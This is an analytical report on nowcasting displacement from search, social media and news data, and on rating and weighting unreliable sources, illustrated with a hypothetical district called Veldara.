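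The scale causes a separate problem, because 100 always marks the highest point in the period the user requests. Suppose a term reaches 100 in January and searches for it triple by June. A new download will show 100 for June and 33 for January. A program that added June's 100 to its old file would record no increase in the month when an analyst would most want to see one. Downloading the whole series again avoids this, but analysts then have to refit the model because every past value has changed.

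### When the data stop coming

A nowcast can also fail because it loses access to its data. Google closed Google Flu Trends to the public in 2015 and offered the underlying data only to selected research teams. Losing Twitter data did more damage to work on displacement, since so much of that work used tweets. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data, and soon afterwards it closed its academic programme, which had given approved researchers up to ten million tweets a month. By the middle of that year, a plan that allowed one million posts a month cost $5,000. At that rate, the 94 million tweets that Al-Emadi and colleagues processed after the earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria would have cost about $470,000.

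A model fitted to Twitter data must be refitted before it can use data from Telegram or TikTok, because users of those platforms differ from Twitter users in age, language and habits. To estimate the new coefficients, analysts need data from the new platform and official counts of displacement for the same period. If the old platform closes in the middle of a crisis, they may have neither a working model nor the counts to build another.

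The EU asylum agency lost social media as a source for legal reasons. Its staff had monitored discussion of routes and smugglers and reported on it to EU governments. In November 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the agency had no legal basis for this work and temporarily banned it, so the agency stopped. The agency's four-week forecasts do not depend on reading people's posts, so they raise fewer privacy problems. Totals of events and searches are therefore probably a safer basis for a long-term system, although analysts cannot use them to check what anyone wrote.

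### Facebook users in Ukraine

Leasure and colleagues avoided one of Google's mistakes when they estimated daily displacement in Ukraine, by tying web data to a known population. Facebook tells advertisers how many active users of a given age and sex are in each region. The team divided each region's users on 25 February 2022 by its pre-war population to get the share of people who used Facebook. They then estimated each day's population by dividing that day's users by this share.

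Suppose that two regions each have a million people and 200,000 Facebook users. After an attack, the first has 120,000 users and the second 240,000. If users are still assumed to be 20 per cent of the population, the estimated populations are 600,000 and 1.2 million, or 1.8 million in total. But if border guards have counted 100,000 people leaving the country, 1.9 million should remain. The team's method therefore multiplies both estimates by 1.9/1.8, giving about 633,000 and 1,267,000. If Facebook use fell by the same proportion everywhere, this step would cancel the resulting error. Google's flu model did not scale its estimates to match a known total.

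The correction works only if Facebook use changes evenly across the country. In Donetsk and Luhansk, the number of users fell to zero on 12 March, almost certainly because communications had failed, so the team kept using the previous day's figures. In Kherson, the method showed 528,000 people, over half the population, leaving by 14 May and 522,000 of them back by 17 May. Leasure and colleagues think that Russian roadblocks turned people around. That may be right, but a temporary loss of internet access would have produced the same pattern.

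The team measured displacement by adding up the population losses in all regions that had shrunk, which came to 5.3 million people by 14 March. It describes these people as internally displaced, but by its own equations the total also includes people who had gone abroad, since they too were missing from their home regions. In the example above, the first region has lost about 367,000 people, of whom 100,000 may be in another country. The total also leaves out anyone who moved within a region. An IOM telephone survey estimated that 6.48 million people were internally displaced in mid-March, a figure of similar magnitude that measures something different. The Facebook figures still helped give the UN the confidence to raise its estimate from about 1.6 million to the much higher survey figure.

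The team had to start collecting data at once because Facebook provides no past figures. Collection began the day after the invasion, so the baseline missed people who had fled on the first day. Anyone planning to use this method in another country should start collecting before a crisis.

### Noise or change?

Random differences between Google Trends downloads and erratic counts from places with few searches are both noise, which averaging reduces. Other problems came from changes: new search features, the unfamiliar vocabulary of the pandemic, the EU's deal with Turkey and the loss of Twitter data. To cope with these, analysts needed recent official counts, a known total to scale their estimates to, or another data source that was already running.

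Some failures belong to both groups. A search term that matches past flu data by chance is noise when the model selects it, but when the match ends, the error looks like a change. A burst of searches after one news story is noise if it fades in a few days, but news coverage that continues all winter changes what a given number of searches means.

The direction of a model's errors can help distinguish noise from bias. If the errors are pure noise, the model should be too high about as often as too low, and the chance of eight overestimates in a row would be only 1 in 256. With weekly flu figures, an analyst could notice such a run within about two months. If official counts reached Veldara only every four months, it would take more than two and a half years.

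## How are sources rated for bias and reliability, and how good are the ratings?

When official counts are as rare as Veldara's, forecasting errors could take years to show that a source is misleading. A rating is quicker to use because somebody has already judged the source. But most ratings were designed for readers deciding which news to trust, and a forecaster needs narrower information, such as how many of the shellings near Veldara a newspaper reports.

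### Leaning and reliability

A source's leaning is the side it favours, and its reliability is how closely its reports match what happened. Suppose the rebels' channel celebrates every rebel advance near Veldara but always names the right village and day. A travel website takes no side in the war but repeats whatever it finds on Facebook. An analyst who wants to date the fighting should prefer the channel, although it is far more partisan. Leaning can still make a source unreliable on particular subjects. The state newspaper may be accurate about flour prices but nearly useless about what the army has shelled, and a single score would average the two.

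Ad Fontes Media, a US company, gives individual articles separate scores for reliability and bias, then combines the scores into a rating for the outlet. At least three analysts, with left, right and centre views, read each article (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, 2023).

Rating a whole outlet takes much less work than checking each claim, since one score covers thousands of articles. But the score treats them all as equally good, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, although disreputable sites often reprint accurate agency stories. Checking each claim avoids this problem, but fact-checkers can get through only a small fraction of what people publish in a day. On social media, the natural thing to rate is the account. However, many witnesses post about a war from accounts with no track record, and an account can change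 hands.

Military and police analysts have long graded the source and the information separately. The usual system, known as the Admiralty code or the NATO system, combines a letter for the source with a number for the information.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
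| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Any letter can go with any number. If a shopkeeper whose posts are usually right reports that Veldara's bridge is down, but a video from the same hour shows cars crossing it, the report is a B5. If a new account reports shelling and three other witnesses also describe it, the report is an F1. An analyst who rated only sources would keep the first report and ignore the second.

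The grid also has weaknesses. Its grades are defined in words rather than probabilities, so two analysts may grade the same report differently, one as "probably true" and the other as "possibly true". An analyst who trusts a source may also give its reports better numbers than they deserve, in which case the second grade adds little to the first. A grade of 1 is meaningful only if the confirming sources did not get the story from each other.

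IDMC gives displacement figures one of three grades, based on the type of organisation they come from. Figures from a government fighting a war therefore get the top grade, while those from a careful local newspaper get the bottom one. IDMC partly makes up for this by prioritising sources it has found objective and accurate.

### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard, a US company, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site either passes or fails each of nine criteria.

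| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
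| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names the people who produce the content | 5 |

A NewsGuard analyst drafts the rating and asks the site to comment on any criterion it may fail. Editors and both chief executives then review it. NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

Suppose three people in Veldara secretly run an accurate newsletter. It does not name its owner, editor or writers and has never printed a correction, so it loses 30 points and scores 70. The state newspaper names its owner and staff and regularly corrects small mistakes, but it also prints the army's false statements as fact. If it fails only the two heaviest criteria, it scores 60. Both scores fall in NewsGuard's "credible with exceptions" band, although a forecaster would much rather have the newsletter. The state newspaper would probably also fail on mixing news with opinion and score 47.5.

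NewsGuard acknowledges it as a weakness of its system that excellent sites in dangerous places score 95 instead of 100 because they cannot name their writers. It also reports that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Some of those changes presumably made the news more accurate, but a site can gain 17.5 points by starting to name its owner, editor and writers, without checking its facts more carefully.

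The criteria have two bigger gaps for early warning. They hardly measure what an outlet leaves out, so a newspaper could score 100 without ever mentioning Veldara. Platforms where users publish directly with little vetting also get a description but no score, so most social media posts have no rating.

### How Media Bias/Fact Check scores an outlet

Researchers widely use the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent website, partly because they are free. MBFC's *Methodology* describes separate scales for bias and factual reporting. The bias scale runs from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Views on the economy and on social questions such as abortion each make up 35 per cent of the score, and the balance of the news reporting and of the editorials each make up 15 per cent. MBFC acknowledges that the scale is still tailored mainly to US politics. If the state newspaper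 and the rebels' channel in Veldara both favoured public ownership and traditional families, they would get similar bias scores, even if each blamed the other's side for every attack.

MBFC's factual scale runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Failed fact checks count for 40 per cent, sourcing and transparency for 25 per cent each, and one-sidedness for 10 per cent. MBFC rarely does original fact checks and mostly relies on those by other organisations from the past five years. A newspaper whose claims nobody checks can therefore score well on fact checks, which carry the most weight. Reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories, but five stories from a local newspaper may not include one about the war.

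A third score, for credibility, combines the two scales. An outlet gets up to four points for factual reporting, three for lack of bias, two for traffic and one for being at least ten years old. It loses one or two points if it comes from a country with little press freedom. Six points or more count as high credibility and three to five as medium. A forecaster who uses this score to measure accuracy is also measuring political leaning and audience size, and a small newspaper is bound to get fewer points for traffic.

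The press-freedom deduction penalises independent journalists for the government they work under, and MBFC does not seem to apply it consistently. The table shows the points for four outlets, calculated from their published ratings with the ten-year bonus included for each.

| Outlet | Country in its entry | Points under the formula | Level under the formula | Published level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
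| Dabanga | Sudan | 3 | Medium | Medium |
| Efecto Cocuyo | Venezuela | 5 | Medium | High |
| Cotejo.info | Venezuela | 4 | Medium | High |
| The Irrawaddy | Thailand | 7 | High | High |

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Efecto Cocuyo* and *Contejo Info* both put Venezuela in the lowest category of freedom, which should take two points off each outlet's score. The published levels make sense only if someone waived the deduction. The waiver may have been fair, since both entries praise the outlets' sourcing, but it means a researcher can't reproduce the ratings from the formula. The Irrawaddy covers Myanmar, but Media Bias/Fact Check's *The Irrawaddy* lists it under Thailand, where no deduction applies. Dabanga, which is based in the Netherlands, is listed under Sudan and loses a point.

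### Registers of state media

A register of state media records who controls an outlet but does not judge its accuracy. State Media Monitor's *Sudan* lists three outlets: the news agency SUNA, the national television broadcaster and Sudan Radio. All three operate under the political authority of the Ministry of Culture and Information.

Such a list is useful because it is easier to establish who controls an outlet than whether its reports are accurate, and because an analyst who knows who controls an outlet can see whose attacks it may play down. But the list covers only one side of Sudan's war. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, let journalists publish only if they act as mouthpieces, according to Afrobarometer's *Even before wartime restrictions, Sudan media faced weak public backing*. An analyst who marked the three state outlets as partisan and treated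 everything else from Sudan as independent would therefore treat the paramilitaries' version of events as independent too. The list also cannot show how much pressure the government puts on private newspapers. Afrobarometer reports that the military authorities restrict which territory the media may cover and recently cut the length of media permits from one year to one week.

### How far expert raters agree

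Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 websites, including those by NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes Media. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The raters generally ranked outlets in a similar order, although their criteria differed.

The raters differed much more in how strictly they scored. On a common scale from 0 to 1, a group of professional fact-checkers put 80 per cent of their sites below 0.60, while Ad Fontes Media put 29 per cent of its sites there. Part of the gap arises because the fact-checkers' list included many fake news sites, but raters also disagreed about the same outlet. Common Dreams, a left-wing US site, got 0.75 from MBFC, 0.60 from Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. A rule that drops every source below 0.60 would keep or delete it depending on whose ratings the analyst used.

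The six sets are also not fully independent, so some of their agreement comes from copying. One set, the Iffy index, consists of sites that MBFC had rated low in credibility, and another combines lists that other organisations had already published.

Lin and colleagues then merged the ratings into a single score for each site, which accounts for 68 per cent of the variation across all the scales. They first had to predict the many missing ratings. They tried several versions and kept the one in which the sets of ratings correlated most strongly, so the 68 per cent probably overstates how much the raters agree. The merged score reduces errors specific to one rater, but not any bias that all the raters share.

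The experts' agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because nobody in this comparison checked an outlet's reports against a record of what happened. The experts may be right about which newsrooms have good habits, and good habits probably lead to more accurate news, but an analyst can't learn from the ratings what share of attacks a newspaper covers.

### Ratings for Sudan, Venezuela and Myanmar

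The rating organisations' coverage figures reveal little about war zones. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* gives a total of more than 35,000 sources, including television and podcasts, and says that the publishers it rates account for over 95 per cent of online engagement with news. Leaving out a newsletter with 3,000 readers in Veldara would barely change that percentage. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which merges existing ratings much as Lin and colleagues did, covers 24,000 websites in more than 100 countries. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* counted 9,850 active sources in July 2026 and broke them down by leaning and factual quality, but not by country.

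Ratings of some outlets that matter for displacement show how the criteria work in a war. Dabanga began in 2008 to report on the crisis in Darfur, and Scholtens's *A radio station in Amsterdam is a lifeline for Sudan* (2025) describes how people rely on its radio station for news of the war. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Dabanga Sudan* rates its factual reporting as "mixed", with a score of 5.0, citing poor sourcing and a lack of transparency about ownership. Neither reason is a finding that its reports were false. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Sudan Tribune* rates that newspaper "mostly factual" but also criticises it for relying on quotes without attribution, although a witness in Darfur may have very good reasons not to be named.

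Misión Verdad is a Venezuelan site that consistently follows the government's line. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Mision Verdad* gives it 6.2 for factual reporting, which is also "mixed", and criticises it for propaganda and a lack of independent verification. A model that used only the factual category would treat an exiled radio station and a pro-government site as equally reliable. Their credibility scores do differ, with the station rated medium and Misión Verdad rated low.

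Ratings can also go out of date. In 2025 Dabanga abruptly cut its morning broadcast because it was short of money, according to Scholtens. If an outlet loses reporters, it may cover fewer attacks, but its rating could stay the same until someone reviews it.

A warning team can measure how well ratings cover its sources by calculating the share of the articles it uses that come from rated outlets. Suppose Veldara's analysts collect 200 articles in a month, 50 from two rated national newspapers and 150 from five unrated local ones. Two of the seven outlets have ratings, but they supply only a quarter of the articles. The share may be even lower for reports of small attacks, because these come mostly from local newspapers.

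In 2020, Singh and colleagues at Georgetown planned to rate the Venezuelan newspapers they used for bias and reliability, and eventually measure the influence of the more biased ones. They considered local newspapers in the local language generally more reliable than social media. Their paper contains no ratings and does not explain how they would assign them. It is unclear whether they ever published any.

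### Can language models rate the rest?

Language models could help cover local newspapers because they can rate an outlet in seconds. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested this, first with an early version of ChatGPT and later with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings and 0.79 with each other.

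Larger models more often declined to rate a site, especially an obscure one, because they had too little information about it. Smaller models gave more answers and made more mistakes. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation with an animal rights group that has the same initials. Only 41 per cent of the sites received a rating from all nine. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same pattern of refusals and made-up answers for the country's 20 most popular outlets. If a model lacks information about a country's leading newspapers, it is unlikely to have enough to rate the newspapers in Veldara.

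Giving a language model an outlet's homepage to read helps it rate obscure outlets. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the homepages of 2,302 English-language sites. The models recognised 85 to 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were worse at recognising reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rated a third of these as unreliable. The models were also more likely to make this mistake if the site leaned right, and two of the three rated most medium-credibility outlets as unreliable. Many local newspapers in a war would probably fall into that middle group.

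These models are now old. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (July 2026), Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi tested a newer one, GPT-5.5, on 300 outlets, 100 each that MBFC had rated low, medium and high credibility. Given up to five articles from each outlet, it matched MBFC's rating 59 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

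Eldifrawi and colleagues did much better by rating articles first and outlets second. Their system isn't given the outlet's name. It uses a language model to assess whether each article is accurate, biased or propagandistic and whether its title is deceptive, and it checks the facts against search results. Recent articles count more, with a weight of 1 for those from the same year as the outlet's latest article, 1/2 for those from the year before, and 1/3 for those from two years before. A decision tree turns the weighted totals into a rating. The rating was correct for 88 per cent of outlets, compared with 83 per cent when all years counted equally. On 60 outlets whose articles were newer than the language model, the system was correct for 92 per cent and GPT-5.5 for 56 per cent.

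The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5. The decision tree had learned MBFC's thresholds from MBFC's ratings of other outlets, while GPT-5.5 had to infer them. The method is still promising for new outlets, because it relies on their articles rather than their reputation. None of the errors that the team examined involved an outlet with eight or more articles. The system rated Fox News as highly credible, contrary to MBFC, based on a single unobjectionable article.

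Two obstacles remain for a district like Veldara. The study used only English articles, and its fact-checking step classes an article as "mixed" if it combines accurate claims with ones the system cannot verify. If a local newspaper is the only one to report a shelling, a search will find nothing to confirm it, and the system may judge the newspaper less credible because of the exclusive reports that make it valuable.

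All of these tests measure how well a program imitates expert raters. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a paper on how AI models treat news brands, is more careful about this than most. It describes MBFC's ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats a match with them as agreement with one professional standard, not as the truth about any outlet.

### Learning reliability from agreement

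Statisticians can estimate how accurate sources are without an expert and without knowing what happened. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the accuracy of doctors who assess the same patients when nobody knows the right diagnosis. It relies on accurate sources tending to agree with each other, because they are all describing the same facts.

The simplest version needs three sources. For each day, a source reports +1 if there was an attack and −1 if there was none. Give each source a score m equal to the share of days on which it is right minus the share on which it is wrong, so a source with 90 per cent accuracy has m = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Define the agreement between two sources, c, in the same way, as the share of days on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose that the sources make their errors independently, and that the errors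 are symmetric, meaning that a source is as likely to miss an attack as to report one on a quiet day. Then the agreement between two sources is the product of their scores:

c<sub>12</sub> = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>, c<sub>13</sub> = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>3</sub>, c<sub>23</sub> = m<sub>2</sub>m<sub>3</sub>.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves the square of m<sub>1</sub>. If the agreements are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, then

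m<sub>1</sub> = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

and the first source is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the second source and 0.4 for the third, or accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent. Scores of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 would produce exactly the same agreements, so the method has to assume that the sources are right more often than they are wrong.

It also needs plenty of data. With only 50 days of reports, an agreement of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.14. If the analysts happened to measure 0.10 instead, and the other two figures stayed the same, the first source's score would be 1.24, which is impossible.

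Dawid and Skene's full method handles any number of sources and drops the assumption of symmetry. It starts with a provisional answer for each day, such as the majority view, and uses those answers to estimate how often each source misses attacks and how often each reports false ones. It then uses these error rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. More accurate sources get more weight. Suppose an attack is as likely as not, a source with 90 per cent accuracy reports one, and two independent sources with 70 per cent accuracy report none. The majority is probably wrong, because the odds of an attack are 9 × (3/7)², or about 1.65 to 1, which is a 62 per cent chance.

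Computer scientists use similar methods, called truth discovery, when websites give conflicting facts. These methods can handle questions with more than two possible answers, such as when reports give three different death tolls for one shelling. They too alternate between rating sources by how believable their claims are and rating claims by how trusted their sources are.

### When sources copy each other

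Independence is the assumption that online news is most likely to violate. Suppose the third source now only reprints the second. Both are then right 80 per cent of the time. They agree every day, and each has an agreement of 0.48 with the first source. The formula now gives the first source a score of √(0.48 × 0.48 / 1) = 0.48, so its estimated accuracy falls from 90 to 74 per cent although its reporting has not changed. The second and third sources each get √(0.48 × 1 / 0.48) = 1 and appear to be perfectly accurate.

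Partial copying also does damage. In the middle column below, the second and third sources keep their original accuracy but share some of their errors, for example because both use the same spokesman. The shared errors raise their agreement from 0.24 to 0.50.

| Estimated accuracy | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source (truly 90%) | 90% | 78% | 74% |
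| Second source (truly 80%) | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| Third source (truly 70%, or 80% as a copy) | 70% | 79% | 100% |

Some shared errors are enough to make the best source look like the worst. Running the full Dawid and Skene method on more sources does not solve this if many of them reprint the same news agency, because the method then treats the agency's version as the provisional truth and rates the other sources against it.

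The same thing could happen if analysts used agreement to judge the raters. In Yang and Menczer's study, two language models typically correlated at 0.79 with each other and at 0.50 with the experts. Putting these correlations into the formula gives about 0.89 for each model and 0.56 for the experts. The models would seem much closer to the truth than the experts, but they may simply have learned the same opinions from similar training text.

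Silence can inflate scores just as copying does. If a program records "no report" as "no attack", two newspapers that never mention Veldara agree every day and get perfect scores. Treating silence as missing data prevents this, but then the program cannot detect that the state newspaper omits most of the army's attacks. One compromise is to count silence as "no attack" only for outlets that regularly cover the district.

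Analysts can reduce the copying problem by merging known reprints and outlets with a common owner before making any estimates. Shared mistakes can reveal less obvious copying. Two newspapers that both report the correct death toll may each have counted the dead, but if both report 17 when the true number was 12, one probably copied the other or both used the same source. This test requires knowing some of the true answers.

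Even a modest set of verified events would be a useful check on learned ratings. If analysts independently established what had happened on 100 days, with attacks on about half of them, the two copies would be wrong on about 20 days and the first source on about 10. The standard errors would be about four and three percentage points, small enough to show that the copies were not perfect. This check is most reliable for places investigators can reach, so a newspaper that did well on events near the main road might still cover outlying villages poorly.

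## Should poor-quality text be removed, down-weighted or calibrated?

Suppose Veldara's analysts have rated their sources as well as they can and given the state newspaper a low rating. They could delete its articles, give them less weight than articles from better sources, or keep them and work out from past weeks what the newspaper's coverage usually means. The last option, called source calibration, can make use of a source that is often wrong, as long as its errors follow a pattern.

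### How each policy works

Analysts usually remove poor-quality text by using a blocklist, which excludes named sources, or an allow-list, which excludes every source not on it. A blocklist would let through a witness who opens an account on the day the shelling starts, but an allow-list would not. Analysts can also filter individual posts and articles, regardless of source.

Down-weighting multiplies each report by a number between 0 and 1. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a framework for modelling strategic scenarios, scores each source as

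Q = w<sub>r</sub>r + w<sub>c</sub>c + w<sub>t</sub>χ

where r is reliability, c is coverage, χ is how finely the source resolves time, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the state newspaper scores 0.2 for reliability, 0.9 for coverage and 0.8 for time. With equal weights its Q is 0.63. If reliability gets 60 per cent of the weight and the others 20 per cent each, Q drops to 0.46. An analyst who excluded every source below 0.5 would keep the newspaper under one choice of weights and lose it under the other.

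Weights can also come from comparing sources with each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) cross-checks sources to estimate how reliable each one is, then takes a weighted majority vote. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) gives less weight to sources that conflict with the rest. Copied reports can mislead both methods, just as they can mislead Dawid and Skene's method.

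Calibration gives each source its own series and its own coefficient. In a normal week, say, the state newspaper publishes ten articles about insecurity in Veldara and the local newspaper publishes two. This week the state newspaper publishes five and the local one eight. In earlier months, the local newspaper wrote more about insecurity before large departures and the state newspaper wrote less. The calibrated model therefore multiplies by the square root of the local newspaper's ratio and divides by the square root of the state newspaper's. Leaving out the rest of the formula, the policies give these estimates:

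| Policy | Calculation | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Count all articles equally | 40 × √(13/12) | 42 |
| Give state articles a weight of 0.2 | 40 × √(9/4) | 60 |
| Remove the state newspaper | 40 × √(8/2) | 80 |
| Calibrate each newspaper | 40 × √(8/2) ÷ √(5/10) | 113 |

Down-weighting only reduces a source's influence, so no weight between 0 and 1 can raise the estimate above 80. Calibration can reverse that influence, so that silence from the state newspaper counts as a warning.

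With only a few past crises, that reversal could be a fluke. Analysts can guard against this by shrinking the coefficient towards a typical value for newspapers. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of methods for combining forecasts, describes one way to blend prior beliefs with T past observations. The observations get a weight of T/(ν<sub>0</sub> + T), where ν<sub>0</sub> expresses how firmly the analysts hold the prior. To apply this to the coefficient, suppose the typical value is 0.5, the estimate from the state newspaper's own data is −0.5, and ν<sub>0</sub> is 20. The blended coefficient is 0.3 after five observations, zero after 20 and −0.25 after 60. The analysts would start to read the newspaper's silence as a warning only after more than 20 observations.

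Analysts need less data if they group outlets, with one series for state media, one for private local newspapers, one for armed groups' channels and one for witnesses' posts. Refitting the model after every official count lets the coefficients adjust as the sources change. The starting values can come from experts. Those consulted for *The underreported death toll of wars* mostly considered local news more accurate than international news, and reports by humanitarian organisations more accurate than the media. They treated new sources as more uncertain than long-established ones. They also noted that each side in a war has reasons to under-report its own losses and exaggerate the enemy's, so an analyst could adjust an army's figure for its own losses upward and its figure for the enemy's downward instead of discarding both.

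### The argument for keeping misinformation

In 2020 Singh and colleagues wrote that they did not plan to remove misinformation from their work on Venezuela. People deciding whether to leave may not realise that a story is biased or wrong, so it can influence them as much as a true one. They wanted to calibrate poor-quality information to understand that influence. The rumours that drew crowds to closed borders in Greece and Morocco are consistent with this reasoning, though few of those people were fleeing a war at the time.

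This plan was untested, and the team expected to need six months of text before it could build models. The team also acknowledged that noise, bias and misinformation were making its detection of events and topics less accurate.

The Georgetown team's argument for keeping false claims applies only to those that potential migrants see and might believe. A hoax about Veldara that circulates among readers in another country can inflate the buzz without influencing anyone in the district. To apply the argument, analysts would need to know who reads each source, which most ratings don't cover.

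### What a false claim can reveal

A false claim can also be worth keeping even if nobody believes it, because it may appear more often before people flee than at other times. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often, and analysts multiply the odds of flight by it.

Suppose that mass flight from Veldara follows 5 per cent of weeks, or odds of 1 to 19. The local newspaper reports attacks, which it is six times as likely to do before a flight as in other weeks. This raises the odds to 6 to 19, a probability of 24 per cent. In the same week, the state broadcaster falsely announces that the district is calm. It has done this before 40 per cent of past flights and in 10 per cent of other weeks, perhaps because the government sees no need to reassure people when nothing is happening. The false claim is therefore four times as likely before a flight. If the two reports are independent given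 the outcome, the odds rise to 24 to 19, a probability of 56 per cent.

An analyst who deletes the broadcaster's claim keeps the probability at 24 per cent but loses the evidence. Down-weighting does worse here. Taking the claim at face value halves the odds and lowers the probability to 14 per cent, while giving it half its usual weight multiplies the odds by √½ and still lowers the probability to 18 per cent. The discounting procedure in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* has the same limit, because it moves part of a source's support to "don't know" and none to the opposite conclusion.

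Independence given the outcome is a demanding condition. It requires the broadcaster to be equally likely to claim calm whether or not the newspaper has reported attacks, both in weeks that precede a flight and in other weeks. In practice the broadcaster may be responding to the newspaper. If it denies every report of attacks and otherwise says nothing, the denial adds no information and the probability of a flight is still 24 per cent. If, among weeks when the newspaper reports attacks, a denial is twice as likely before a flight as at other times, the probability is 39 per cent.

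The analysts also have to know that the claim is false. If their only evidence is the newspaper's report, they have counted that report twice. A safer variable is whether the broadcaster claimed calm at all, since a program can record that without judging whether the claim is true. Its likelihood ratio would probably be lower than 4, because the broadcaster also claims calm when Veldara is calm.

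### The case for removal

The example assumes a ratio of 4, which analysts would in practice have to estimate from past events. Suppose they know of five past flights, two of which followed a false claim of calm, and 100 quiet weeks, ten of which contained such a claim. The estimate is again 4, but its 95 per cent range is roughly 1.2 to 14. Even if the newspaper's ratio of 6 were exactly right, the probability of flight could be anywhere from 27 to 81 per cent. A team with data on so few crises may reasonably prefer a simpler model and its estimate of 24 per cent.

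The broadcaster's behaviour can also change. If a new director has it announce calm every week, the announcement becomes uninformative, but analysts who still use the old ratio will report 56 per cent when they should report 24. Refitting corrects this slowly because the flights that could expose the mistake are rare. A government that learns its denials have become a warning signal could also deliberately stop issuing them before offensives, or issue them at random. Removing the source's text prevents this manipulation, but a blocked source can publish the same claims through a new outlet.

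Analysts should merge copies of the same report under any of the three policies. If two newspapers print one agency report of attacks and the analysts apply the ratio of 6 twice, the odds become 36 to 19 and the probability 65 per cent, when the evidence justifies only 24 per cent. *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?* (Boivin and Ng, 2003) shows that accidentally including every series twice does not improve the precision of an estimate of what the series have in common.

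How to treat sources that are merely careless depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose ten careful sources have errors with a variance of 1 and ten careless ones have errors with a variance of 4. The table shows the error variance of the average for each way of treating the careless sources.

| Treatment of the careless sources | Their errors are independent | Their errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
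|---|---|---|
| Count them equally | 0.125 | 0.575 |
| Remove them | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Give them the best possible weight | 0.080 | 0.096 |

When careless sources make independent errors, removing them gives a better average than weighting all sources equally, but giving them less weight is better still. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because anything below two thirds of a careful source's weight improves on removal. When the careless sources share errors, the best possible weight improves on removal by only 4 per cent, and anything above about a tenth of a careful source's weight is worse than removal. Removal is therefore a sensible choice for a group of outlets that repeat the same spokesman.

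Economists have found something similar in real data. Boivin and Ng forecast eight economic series from the common trends in 147 series, most of which had strongly correlated errors. Trends extracted from as few as 40 pre-screened series often forecast as well as or better than trends from all 147. Weighting the series generally improved forecasts too. *On the Design of Data Sets for Forecasting with Dynamic Factor Models* (2016) also improved its nowcasts of economic growth in the euro area, Germany and France by dropping uninformative series.

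Estimating weights has often worked poorly when data are scarce. A simple average of forecasts often beats weights that should be better in theory, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022), the usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights outweigh the gain from using them. Trimming avoids most of this problem by dropping the worst forecasts and averaging the rest. But *Forecast combinations* warns that selecting only the most accurate forecasts can leave ones that are too similar, and a warning system that kept only the five best-rated national newspapers would run that risk.

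Removal also needs data to show which text is uninformative. *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data* (2019), which uses Google searches to nowcast Dutch unemployment, discards search terms that are irrelevant to unemployment. Because true unemployment is unobserved, it tests the terms against the estimate its labour force model produces without the searches. Veldara has no equivalent of a regular labour force survey. Its analysts would have to choose what to delete using the old, patchy counts that also make calibration difficult, or rely on ratings made for other purposes.

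### What the nearest tests found

No study found so far compares removing, down-weighting and calibrating poor-quality text in forecasts of displacement or conflict. *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning* (Walterskirchen, 2026) compares ways of turning text into variables for predicting conflict, such as counting words from a conflict dictionary, but not ways of treating weak sources. Tests from other fields cover parts of the question.

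Removing spam can greatly reduce the volume of text. In a sample from the Chinese platform Weibo, *Dynamics of Trends and Attention in Chinese Social Media* (2013) identified 4,985 suspected spam accounts, about 1 per cent of users. Deleting their retweets, and other people's retweets of their posts, removed 49 per cent of all retweets. Of the accounts with the highest retweet ratios, 88 per cent were no longer accessible, which suggests that most of them had been spammers. The study made no forecasts, so it does not show whether the filtered volume is a better predictor.

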